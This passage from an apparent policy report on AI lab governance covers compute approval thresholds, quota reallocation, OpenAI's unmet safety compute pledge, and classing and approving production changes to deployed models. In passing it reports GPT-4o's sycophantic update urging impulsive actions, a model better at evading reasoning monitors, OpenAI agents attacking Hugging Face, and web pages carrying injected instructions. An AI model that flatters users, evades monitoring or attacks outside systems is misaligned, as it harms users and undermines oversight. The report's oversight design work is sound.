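Now suppose the lab sends an alert only if it finds a second sign, such as several accounts running the same specification. If that sign appears in 2 percent of innocent cases and 80 percent of malicious ones, the lab gets about 104 alerts a year. It has a one-in-five chance of missing the malicious employee, but investigators can spend several hours on each alert instead of 30 minutes.

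The scheduler should also combine related holds into one approval request. In the ten-job example, jobs five to ten would all exceed the limit, and one request covering all six is easier to judge than six requests. Warning the project when it reaches 15,000 accelerator-hours takes no reviewer time and lets an honest team ask for approval before its work stops.

Limits can vary with risk. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026), the Treasury requires some businesses near the Mexican border, such as currency exchanges, to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, instead of only those above $10,000. Orders like this last at most 180 days. A lab could lower its limits for projects that use its best model's weights, or for one cluster after an incident, and have the lower limits expire on a set date unless somebody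 renews them.

Raising limits for people the lab knows well would be riskier. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), the Treasury is considering something similar for banks, which could take into account how long they have known a customer. A long record makes an honest explanation more likely, but a malicious insider may have worked at the lab for years, and a thief who takes over an account would also get its higher limit.

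FinCEN does not require banks to record why they decided not to file a suspicious activity report, but it suggests that a short statement is usually enough for banks that choose to do so. A lab should require its reviewers to write such a statement whenever they dismiss an alert, because reviewers sometimes dismiss correct alerts, as Anthropic's reviewers did with alerts about flawed training environments.

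### A standing budget for each project

If a project keeps reaching its limit, its members will keep asking for approval, and the approver will see only one piece of the work each time. Approving a budget in advance lets the approver judge all of it at once. Government buyers have long used such arrangements. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) recommends "bulk funding", in which an official reserves a lump sum for a set period instead of authorising the money for each purchase. It also provides for blanket purchase agreements, which suit buyers who, much like researchers, know roughly what they will need but not the exact items or quantities.

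The table adapts the terms of a blanket purchase agreement to the earlier example of a project on long documents.

| Blanket purchase agreement | Compute budget |
|---|---|
| General description of the goods or services | Purpose, permitted starting weights and datasets, and where the output may go |
| Set period, with a total amount if the buyer chooses one | Two weeks and 50,000 accelerator-hours |
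| Limit on each purchase | 1,000 accelerator-hours per job |
| List of people who may buy | The project's members, by name |
| Review of a random sample at least once a year | Review of 12 random jobs at the end of the two weeks |

Suppose the project runs 240 jobs of 200 accelerator-hours each, 48,000 in all. At 15 minutes per job, approving every job would take 60 hours. Approving the budget might take an hour, and checking 12 jobs afterwards would take three hours. The researchers would wait for approval once instead of 240 times and would have no reason to split their work to avoid asking for it.

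A budget is still a broad approval, so anyone who takes over a member's account could use whatever remains of the 50,000 accelerator-hours. The sample of 12 jobs, like an auditor's sample of changes, would probably miss a single bad one. The limits on weights, data and destinations therefore matter more than the number of hours. A job that goes outside those limits should need its own approval, even if the budget has hours left.

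A researcher who belongs to five projects can also combine five budgets, each of which looked reasonable to its approver. Each budget request should list every other budget the project's members hold, and the lineage total should continue to run across all of them. When a project asks for its next budget, the approver can begin by reviewing what the last 50,000 accelerator-hours produced.

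## Approving changes to quotas and to the approval rules

A project's compute budget limits how much compute it can use before someone reviews its work, but does not guarantee that chips will be available. Availability depends on the team's quota and three related settings. Borrowing lets a team use chips that other teams have left idle. Priority determines which job starts first when chips are short and, on many clusters, whether a waiting job can interrupt a running one. A reservation sets chips aside for one team or job for a fixed period.

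These settings can replace one another. A team with a quota of 500 chips and permission to borrow 4,000 more can run the same jobs as a team with a quota of 4,500, as long as other teams leave enough chips idle. If its jobs can also interrupt other teams' jobs, it doesn't have to wait for idle chips. An approval rule that covered only quotas would leave three other ways to move the same capacity without approval.

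Priority matters most at a lab that has promised more chips than it owns. If quotas add up to 10,000 chips on a cluster of 8,000, then on a day when every team requests its full quota, requests for 2,000 chips go unmet. A safety team with a quota of 1,500 and the lowest priority could get nothing that day, even though nobody had changed its quota.

A quota change can matter as much as a large job because it affects every job that follows. A quota also limits the damage if the approval check fails, because an unapproved job still cannot use more chips than its team's quota allows.

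### A team that goes from 500 chips to 4,500

In this example, a lab has 8,000 chips for research and internal work. A team that studies AI agents has 500 of them, and an administrator gives it 4,000 more. The table uses the earlier assumptions about H100 speed and agents per chip.

| What the agents team can do | With 500 chips | With 4,500 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours in a day | 12,000 | 108,000 |
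| Time to use 100,000 accelerator-hours | 8.3 days | 22 hours |
| Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 585 days | 65 days |
| AI agents running at once | 3,125 | 28,125 |

The team could now train a model above the EU's systemic-risk threshold in about two months. It would still need approval for each large job, but an approver who reads only the job request won't see where the chips came from. In this example, they came from four places:

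| Source of the chips | Before | After | Effect if the work uses the whole quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 1,500 | 500 | A 10-day experiment takes 30 days |
| Model evaluation | 1,000 | 500 | Three days of tests before a release take six |
| Data generation | 3,000 | 1,500 | The team produces half as much training data |
| Reserve for outages and customer demand | 2,000 | 1,000 | The lab can replace 1,000 failed chips instead of 2,000 |

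The evaluation team's loss is the smallest but may be the most dangerous. If the release date stays the same, the team will have to drop half its tests, so the reallocation weakens a safety control even though nobody has changed the control itself.

### Which reallocations need approval

A lab can measure a loan in accelerator-hours. A loan of 4,000 chips comes to 48,000 accelerator-hours if it lasts one 12-hour night and 2.88 million if it lasts 30 days. A permanent transfer has no end date, so the lab has to measure it in chips. As with jobs, the numbers below are illustrative.

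| Change | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Borrowing idle chips that the owner can take back within 30 minutes | Nobody |
| Moving chips to the public service during an outage | Nobody for 24 hours, then one approver outside both teams |
| Fixed loan or reservation of up to 100,000 accelerator-hours, or transfer of up to 100 chips | The managers of both teams |
| Larger loan, reservation or transfer | One approver outside both teams |
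| Transfer of more than 1,000 chips | Two approvers from different reporting lines |
| Any change that cuts safety or evaluation capacity, or gives other work priority over it | Two approvers from different reporting lines, one of them from the safety team |

If more than one row applies, the strictest should decide, except that automatic borrowing never needs approval while the owner can still recall the chips. The lab needs a rolling total of the chips each team has gained over perhaps 90 days, just as it needs one for split jobs. It should also treat any loan that lasts more than 30 days as a transfer, because the owner may have stopped asking for the chips back only after its projects shrank to fit what remains.

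Automatic borrowing should be exempt from this rule. Most of it is harmless, and requiring researchers to ask before using idle chips would waste capacity without making anyone safer.

### Consent or notice for the team that loses capacity

The team that would lose chips is the approver most likely to read a reallocation request carefully, because its manager knows which experiments would stop and has a strong reason to ask why the other team needs the chips.

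But a lab has to be able to change its priorities, and few teams would ever give up capacity if they could all refuse. Labs have no spare compute to draw on instead. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, quotes Brockman as saying that OpenAI will not have enough compute for even its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems. Almost any reallocation there takes chips from work that somebody considers important.

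For most transfers, a lab should probably give the team losing quota notice and a right to object, but not a veto. The team might get two working days to describe what it would have to stop, and the approver would have to answer in writing. If the team does safety research or evaluation, the transfer should require the head of safety's consent, because the team may have to report problems with the projects that would get its chips. Only the chief executive and a director, acting together, should be able to overrule a refusal, and the record should name both.

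Consent from the team giving up quota can't replace the outside approver, because a manager with idle chips may give up 4,000 of them without caring how the other team will use them.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

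Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received that compute, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said the team's share was never close to 20 percent and came from the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, a vice-president of research, told the team when requests were refused, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

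Kahn's sources were anonymous, and no public documents support most of what they said, but Leike wrote under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OODA Loop carries a team member's account that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount, though this person may be one of Kahn's sources. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* says a later *New Yorker* investigation found that the team received 1 to 2 percent. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

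OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Quartz, which repeated his findings, got no immediate response either. Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike publicly, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". The parts of their reply that Kahn quotes do not mention the 20 percent.

One source told Kahn that nobody had defined how to calculate the pledge. The possible readings differ enormously. Take a lab that had 10,000 chips on the day of such a promise and has 40,000 in the fourth year:

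| Reading of the pledge | Chips in year 1 | Chips in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original compute every year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% of the original compute each year | 500 | 500 |
| 1% for three years, then the remaining 17% | 100 | 1,700 |
| 20% of whatever the lab has at the time | 2,000 | 8,000 |

OpenAI's wording refers to compute secured "to date", which rules out the last reading but doesn't clearly rule out the others. If most of the compute was to come in the fourth year, OpenAI had not yet missed a deadline when it disbanded the team, although the team could then no longer receive the rest.

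Neither outsiders nor, apparently, the team itself could see any mechanism for enforcing the pledge, either. A lab could make such a promise enforceable by entering it in the scheduler as a minimum quota, with a start date, a definition of which work counts and a rule that no executive can lower it alone. Other teams could borrow chips the safety team wasn't using, so few would sit idle. With a quota, the safety team would not need a senior ally to argue for its compute. According to Kahn's sources, Superalignment lost the only person with enough influence to do that when Sutskever left.

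### Later commitments and disclosures

Altman restated the promise in August 2024. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reproduces his post, which said OpenAI had committed "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". The original pledge covered one research effort, but this wording could include ordinary product safety work, such as screening ChatGPT conversations. It also dropped the reference to compute secured by July 2023.

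A different figure of about 20 percent, reported in August 2026, is the compute overhead of the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after its agents attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026). The figure applies only to the inference OpenAI monitors, not to all its internal inference (Heath, 2026). This overhead comes from one safeguard and does not fulfil the earlier pledge.

According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, as did 12 percent of the compute used for research done by AI itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds the company's caveat that some safety research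 needs human expertise more than computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that outside evaluators working inside the company will monitor such figures. This would let outsiders notice if the safety share fell, but nothing obliges Anthropic to keep it at any particular level.

In November 2026, Anthropic committed time and staff instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation to slow frontier development and describes the company's voluntary first steps. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), these include postponing the training of its next model by at least six weeks and moving more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to safety-related projects. Apart from Altman's restatement, no lab appears to have since promised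 safety work a fixed share of its compute.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of compute used for capabilities research. Each company would log every workload with its user, chip type, GPU-hours, model and data, classify it as capabilities work or not, and publish the totals for audit. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent. They argue that a company determined to mislead could defeat the basic method, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. Classification would be just as contentious for a minimum safety share, since a lab could meet its target by relabelling projects as safety work. The person who decides what counts as safety work should therefore not be responsible for meeting the target.

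### Why one editor can undo the whole rule

All the approvals described so far depend on settings that somebody maintains. If a job needs two approvers but one administrator can raise the approval threshold, then for that administrator the job needs no approvers. The change might last ten minutes and leave the job running for a month. A control over these settings has to cover at least the following:

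- the approval thresholds, and the periods over which the scheduler adds up use
- the list of approvers, their public keys, and the staff records that show who reports to whom
- exemptions for particular people, projects, queues or service accounts
- the lists of protected weights, datasets and outside connections that trigger approval
- the minimum quotas for safety work
- the rule for changing any of these settings

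Staff records are easy to forget because another department usually keeps them. If the scheduler uses them to confirm that two approvers have different managers, a mistaken entry can make approvers who share a manager look independent.

A change to a rule should need at least as much approval as the most dangerous job it could let through. For a lab with the three-tier rule, that means two people from different reporting lines must approve any change that weakens it. One person should be able to tighten a rule immediately, for example by lowering a threshold after an incident.

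It isn't always obvious whether a change weakens a rule, so software should check the last 30 days of jobs against the proposed settings and list those that would have escaped review. A reviewer can judge this list much more easily than a changed number in a file. In the earlier example of 5,000 jobs a day, raising the threshold from 1,000 accelerator-hours to 10,000 would exempt 75 jobs and 225,000 accelerator-hours a day from the size rule.

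Adding or removing an approver should require two approvals, because adding someone who always agrees or removing someone who refuses can weaken the rule. The exception is that the security team must be able to suspend an approver immediately if that person's account may have been stolen. The suspension should end after 24 hours unless a second person confirms it, so that nobody can use it to silence an objector.

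### Reviewed configuration, separate owners and a delay

The lab can keep its quotas and approval rules as text files in the same kind of protected repository as its production code, so that nobody can change them without review. The scheduler should load only a revision with the required signatures. Software should also compare the settings in use with the signed revision every few minutes, because an administrator might be able to alter the running copy directly.

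Different groups should own different files. Security could own the thresholds, the safety team the exemptions and minimum quotas, and the identity team the approver list. Each change to a file would need approval from the file's owner and from someone in another group. None of these owners should be able to start large jobs, and the administrators who run the cluster should not own any of the files.

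A change that weakens a rule should then wait, perhaps for three working days, before it takes effect. The delay lets an employee notice that somebody has used her account to approve a change, and gives the two approvers time to reconsider a decision they made under pressure. A change that shortens the delay must wait for the existing delay to pass. Jobs already in the queue should have to meet the stricter of the old and new rules, or a requester could submit a job early and wait for the threshold to rise.

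During those three days, every approver should receive a notice with the old and new settings, the change's author, the reason for it and the affected jobs. If each of 50 approvers has a 5 percent chance of reading the notice closely enough to spot a bad change, the chance that at least one spots it is 92 percent. If frequent notices reduce each person's chance to 1 percent, the figure falls to 39 percent. Both figures assume that approvers read independently, which is optimistic when each can expect someone else to check. The lab should therefore combine routine changes into one weekly notice, send changes that weaken controls separately, and let any approver block a change until its owners answer the objection.

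Like approvals, exemptions should expire, perhaps after 30 days, so that someone has to justify renewing any that the lab still needs.

When work is too urgent to wait three days, the lab should use an emergency override for that job, with a second person's approval, and leave the rule as it is. Raising the threshold instead would affect everyone until somebody remembered to lower it, whereas the override ends with the job.

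## Deciding what counts as a production change to a deployed model

A production change is any change that can alter what a deployed model does or who may use it. The definition is deliberately broad because a one-line edit can undo an approval rule or change how a model treats millions of people. It also covers moving a model to a new type of chip, because somebody has to check that the answers stay the same, even if the engineer expects them to.

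### An inventory of eleven parts

| Part | What it does | A small change that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Produce the model's answers | A short fine-tuning run to make answers friendlier |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | One added line that limits the length of answers |
| Sampling settings | Control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities | Slightly more randomness |
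| Safety classifiers | Block requests and answers that score above a cut-off | A cut-off of 0.7 instead of 0.5 |
| Routing | Sends each request to one of several models or groups of servers | Easy-looking questions go to a cheaper model |
| Tools and permissions | Let the model search, run code or act in other systems | The model may send emails as well as draft them |
| Memory and retrieval | Add saved facts or documents to the model's input | A new collection of documents |
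| Numerical precision | Sets how many bits the chips use for each number | 8 bits instead of 16, to save memory |
| Serving code | Runs the model and assembles its input | Old text disappears from long conversations |
| Feature flags | Switch functions on or off without new code | Logging stops for one group of accounts |
| Customer exemptions | Give one customer different limits or safeguards | A laboratory may ask biology questions that others may not |

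The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 10,000 are dangerous. Raising its classifier's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 would increase the share of dangerous requests it misses from 5 to 10 percent and reduce the share of harmless requests it wrongly blocks from 0.5 to 0.2 percent. Changing that one number would let through about 300,000 more harmless requests a day, but it would also double the number of dangerous requests that get through, from 500 to 1,000.

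A lab can't detect most of these changes from the model's weights. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology research, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and had no extra training. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On a test of knowledge about biological risks, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent of questions, while Astra refused 29.2 percent. OpenAI restricted the model to approved organisations and published its evaluations in the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). OpenAI was right to treat this as a separate release, although a hash of the weights would have shown no change.

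The model's name is no more reliable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 while the coding tool Codex kept the July version under the same name. A lab should therefore record the exact version of all eleven parts for each service, and have software list the differences whenever someone proposes a change.

Approvers also need to see the whole configuration, because changing one part can weaken another. OpenAI found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). New weights can therefore make a monitor less effective even if nobody has edited it.

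### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

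OpenAI's automated tests of the update, which covered personality and skills such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its deployment tests measured it.

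OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few people's unease. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An approver who reviewed each change separately could have approved all of them without noticing the problem.

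A two-person rule would probably not have stopped this release, because several people had already examined it and the hard part was deciding how much weight to give the testers' doubts. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over a behavioural problem even when the A/B test looks good. A lab could also hold a release when a tester objects, until somebody has tested the specific suspicion. In this case, that might have meant spending a few days writing a test for flattery. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers object to updates that turn out to be harmless, so it is unclear how often such a rule would delay a release needlessly.

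### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that arose in the systems that run Claude, without any change to the weights.

| Fault | Began in 2025 | What it affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, which reached the last platform by 18 September |
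| A misconfiguration made very unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September; no share given | Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September |
| New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler fault | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share given | Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

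The first fault spread because Anthropic made a routine change on 29 August to how it balanced traffic between servers. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and their next messages were then likely to go there too. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI.

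Anthropic's usual tests did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Random variation in test scores also hides small faults. If a model answers 80 percent of test questions correctly and misrouting halves this rate, then misrouting 0.8 percent of requests would lower the overall score by 0.32 percentage points. With 1,000 questions for each version, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the drop would be too small to detect. The lab would need about 125,000 questions per version for the drop to be twice the standard error. If 16 percent of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by 6.4 points, and about 300 questions per version would be enough.

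The test questions also have to take the same route as users' requests. A test sent straight to a correctly configured server would not have detected the misrouting, however many questions it contained. Anthropic has said it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

The compiler fault surfaced after Anthropic removed an old workaround in August 2025. Anthropic had added the workaround in December 2024 because its chips calculated some probabilities with 16 bits and others with 32, so different parts of the software could get different results for which token was most likely and drop it. Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. A request to delete an old workaround looks like routine cleanup, and few reviewers would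 have asked what else the workaround was doing.

### Comparable cases in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes, from the spring of 2026, that made Claude Code worse without altering the model's weights.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long Claude thinks, from high to medium. Long thinking had made the program appear frozen, and internal tests suggested that medium effort reduced intelligence only slightly. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Most users had kept the medium default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, which is why a change to a default deserves more scrutiny than a new option.

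On 26 March, Anthropic released code meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the code cleared it on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The fault had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude's final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every system prompt change to Claude Code.

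Another approval would probably not have caught the second of these faults, since reviewers had already read the code. Requiring approvers to see the broad tests before signing off might well have caught the third.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted shorter and less flattering answers. The update had known drawbacks. The new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, and its score on a mental-health test fell from 51.7 to 48.7. If both scores are equally uncertain, that drop is a little more than twice its standard error.

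Accepting those losses may have been reasonable. But a request that mentioned only shorter answers would have left out the main reason to refuse, so every request should list what got worse in testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists useful points of comparison, including health answers, invented facts, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, and compliance with restrictions.

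Approvers need that comparison before they decide whether to release, though publishing it afterwards may be soon enough for outsiders. OpenAI, for example, updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and published its comparison of the old and new versions, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on 27 October.

### Five hard cases

Moving a model to different hardware counts as a production change even if engineers intend every answer to stay the same. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips under strict equivalence standards, and it still had faults that appeared on only one of them. A lab can't require identical text as proof that the model is unchanged, because chips differ in how they round numbers and order additions, and a tiny difference in probability can change one word and then the text that follows. The lab should instead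 set tolerances in advance for the probabilities on a fixed set of prompts, for test scores and for refusals of dangerous requests.

An experiment on 1 percent of users is a production change for those users. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, such an experiment would have reached 5 million people a week. The approver should agree to the share of users, the end date and the results that would stop the experiment. Extending the change to everyone needs a new approval, based on the experiment's results. The software must also choose the users at random, because an engineer who can pick them could use a "1 percent experiment" to give one ministry or company a different model, which is a customer exemption.

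Deploying a model inside the company also counts as a production change, because employees are users. OpenAI treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. A project's members could try a model in isolation without a new approval, as with small experiments on the best model's weights, but they would need one before other staff, or agents working for them, used it for real work.

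A supplier may make a change that no one at the lab requested. For example, a cloud company might update its servers, or a search company might change its ranking. If the lab can choose the version, it should stay on a fixed one and treat each upgrade as a separate production change. If it can't, it needs a contract that requires advance notice and a daily test that would detect a difference. Neither approach would have been enough in Anthropic's case, because the compiler fault already existed and Anthropic's own change exposed it.

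Retrieved content is the hardest case because nobody can approve every edit to the web. The lab can approve which sources the model may search, how the software ranks and filters them, and what the model may do after reading them. The last of these matters because a web page can contain text written to look like instructions to the model. Switching on web search is itself a production change because it can affect the model's performance. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected one of Astra's scores on a biology test from 61.6 to 59.2 percent because the original had used web search and the comparison models' scores had not.

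Documents the lab writes itself need a stricter rule. If the model reads the same policy document before every answer, that document works as part of the system prompt, so an edit to it should need the same approval as any other edit to the prompt.

### Three legal definitions of a significant change

Regulators have a similar problem, because a product they assessed once may change every week.

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification." Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes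 that the provider determined in advance and documented.

A lab can follow the Act in considering a model's purpose when deciding what counts as a production change. A model that the lab approved for drafting emails needs a new approval before it starts screening job applicants, even if all eleven parts stay the same. The Act's compliance test is less useful for daily work, since a change can make a model much worse without breaching any legal requirement.

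Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the test is instead whether the developer's reasons for considering a model safe still hold. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets this and other legal requirements. The framework says OpenAI updates a model's safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The examples given are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration that materially raises the risk, and a serious incident.

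OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

The six-month check is worth copying because it would catch a long series of small changes that nobody considered material. The exceptions suit a report but not an approval, because a faulty model can do a lot of harm in a month and the second person is supposed to judge whether a new version is "similarly safe".

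The US regime for medical devices is the closest to what a lab needs. A device maker normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

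The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices divides the plan into three parts, which a lab could adapt for moving a model between types of server:

1. **Description of modifications.** The plan names three server types and one set of weights. It does not cover a fourth type or a new precision.
2. **Modification protocol.** Before each move, software runs 10,000 fixed prompts through the public route and compares the results with limits that the approvers set in advance. If the results fall outside any limit, the move stops.
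3. **Impact assessment.** The requester lists what could go wrong, such as a safety classifier that scores the same request differently on another chip, and explains which test would reveal it.

The plan, like a change to the approval rules, should need as much approval as the most serious change it allows, and it should expire, as any approval should. It would also have to bar anyone from loosening a limit after seeing a failed test. The FDA reviews and approves a device maker's plan from outside the company, whereas only a lab's own staff can question its plan.

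### Approval levels by effect and reversibility

A lab can set the approval level for a change according to how much harm it might do and how completely the lab could undo it. The lab should judge harm by the worst plausible result, because nearly every change is intended as an improvement. In judging whether a change can be undone, the lab has to consider what people might do while it is live. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o, but that could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. According to Infobae, one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

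As with jobs, a release that combines several changes falls under the strictest level that applies to any of them, and the tests should cover the combination. An approver should also be able to move a change to a stricter class, because software can detect an edit to the system prompt but not whether the new line concerns punctuation or, as in the Grok incidents, how the model treats a political subject.

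This classification would not have stopped all the faults described here. Anthropic's traffic change of 29 August 2025 would probably have counted as routine and needed no new approval. The best protection would have been for the pre-approved plan to require a test that ordinary requests still reached the right servers.

| Class of change | Worst plausible effect | Ease of reversal | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
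| Adding servers of a tested type, or moving traffic between them | Worse answers for some users | Minutes, once somebody finds the cause | None, if a pre-approved plan covers it and its tests pass |
| Making a safety classifier stricter | Refusals of harmless requests | Minutes | None beforehand; a colleague reviews it the next day |
| New system prompt wording, sampling settings or defaults, or a random experiment on up to 1% of users | Misleading or manipulative answers | Minutes, but users may have acted on the answers | One approver |
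| New retrieval source, precision, serving code, compiler or chip type | Worse answers or weaker safeguards in part of the traffic | Hours or days, because the cause is hard to find | One approver, who sees comparison tests |
| New weights, for the public or for wide internal use | Harmful behaviour towards every user, or a secret loyalty | About a day, but users may have acted on the answers | Two approvers from different reporting lines |
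| A tool or permission that lets the model act in outside systems | Damage to other people's systems | Minutes to switch off, but the damage may be permanent | Two approvers from different reporting lines |
| Weaker classifiers, monitoring or logging, or an exemption for one customer or employee | Dangerous help that nobody notices | Minutes to restore, but the lab can't recall the answers | Two approvers from different reporting lines, one of them from the safety team |
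| Giving the weights to anyone outside the lab | Permanent loss of control over safeguards and use | Impossible | Two approvers from different reporting lines, one of them from the safety team, and the board's consent |

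## Releasing a production change and rolling it back

An approval protects users only if the text that goes live is the text the approver read. This is hardest to guarantee for a system prompt, because an engineer can edit one in a minute and the new version can reach every user a few minutes later.

Suppose a chatbot's system prompt includes the line "If the user asks about a medicine, recommend seeing a doctor." Users complain that they get this advice even when they ask whether to take a tablet with food. An engineer proposes a new line: "If the user asks about a medicine, answer the question directly." New prompt wording needs one approver under the classes of change above.

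### One prompt edit, from proposal to rollback

| Step | What the approver sees | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The complaints, the services affected, and what might get worse | Any engineer |
| Comparison | The old and new text, and the complete input the model would receive in sample conversations | Software produces it |
| Behavioural tests | Scores for both versions, with examples of answers that changed | Software runs a fixed set, and the requester can add tests but not remove any |
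| Second approval | All of the above, plus the release stages and the results that would stop the release | The approver, who cannot edit the text |
| Release to 1% of users | Confirmation that every server involved has the approved version | The requester starts it, and software copies the text |
| Monitoring | Results for the 1% beside results for everyone else | Software or the on-call engineer can stop the release |
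| Full release | The results of the trial | The approver signs again, and software extends the release |
| Rollback | A notice with the time and reason | The on-call engineer |

Nobody in this procedure has permission to edit the live prompt by hand. The release software rejects any text whose hash differs from the approved text's hash, so letting the requester start the release adds little risk.

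For the comparison, software should assemble the model's complete input before and after the edit and mark every difference, not just the edited line. Many prompts are templates, text files with blanks and optional passages that software fills in when a conversation begins. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes xAI's published prompts as templates. Other instructions may come from outside the template. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) mentions that the prompts Anthropic publishes for Claude's apps omit the descriptions of the model's tools. The software should take the "before" version from the running service, because the file in the repository may not match it.

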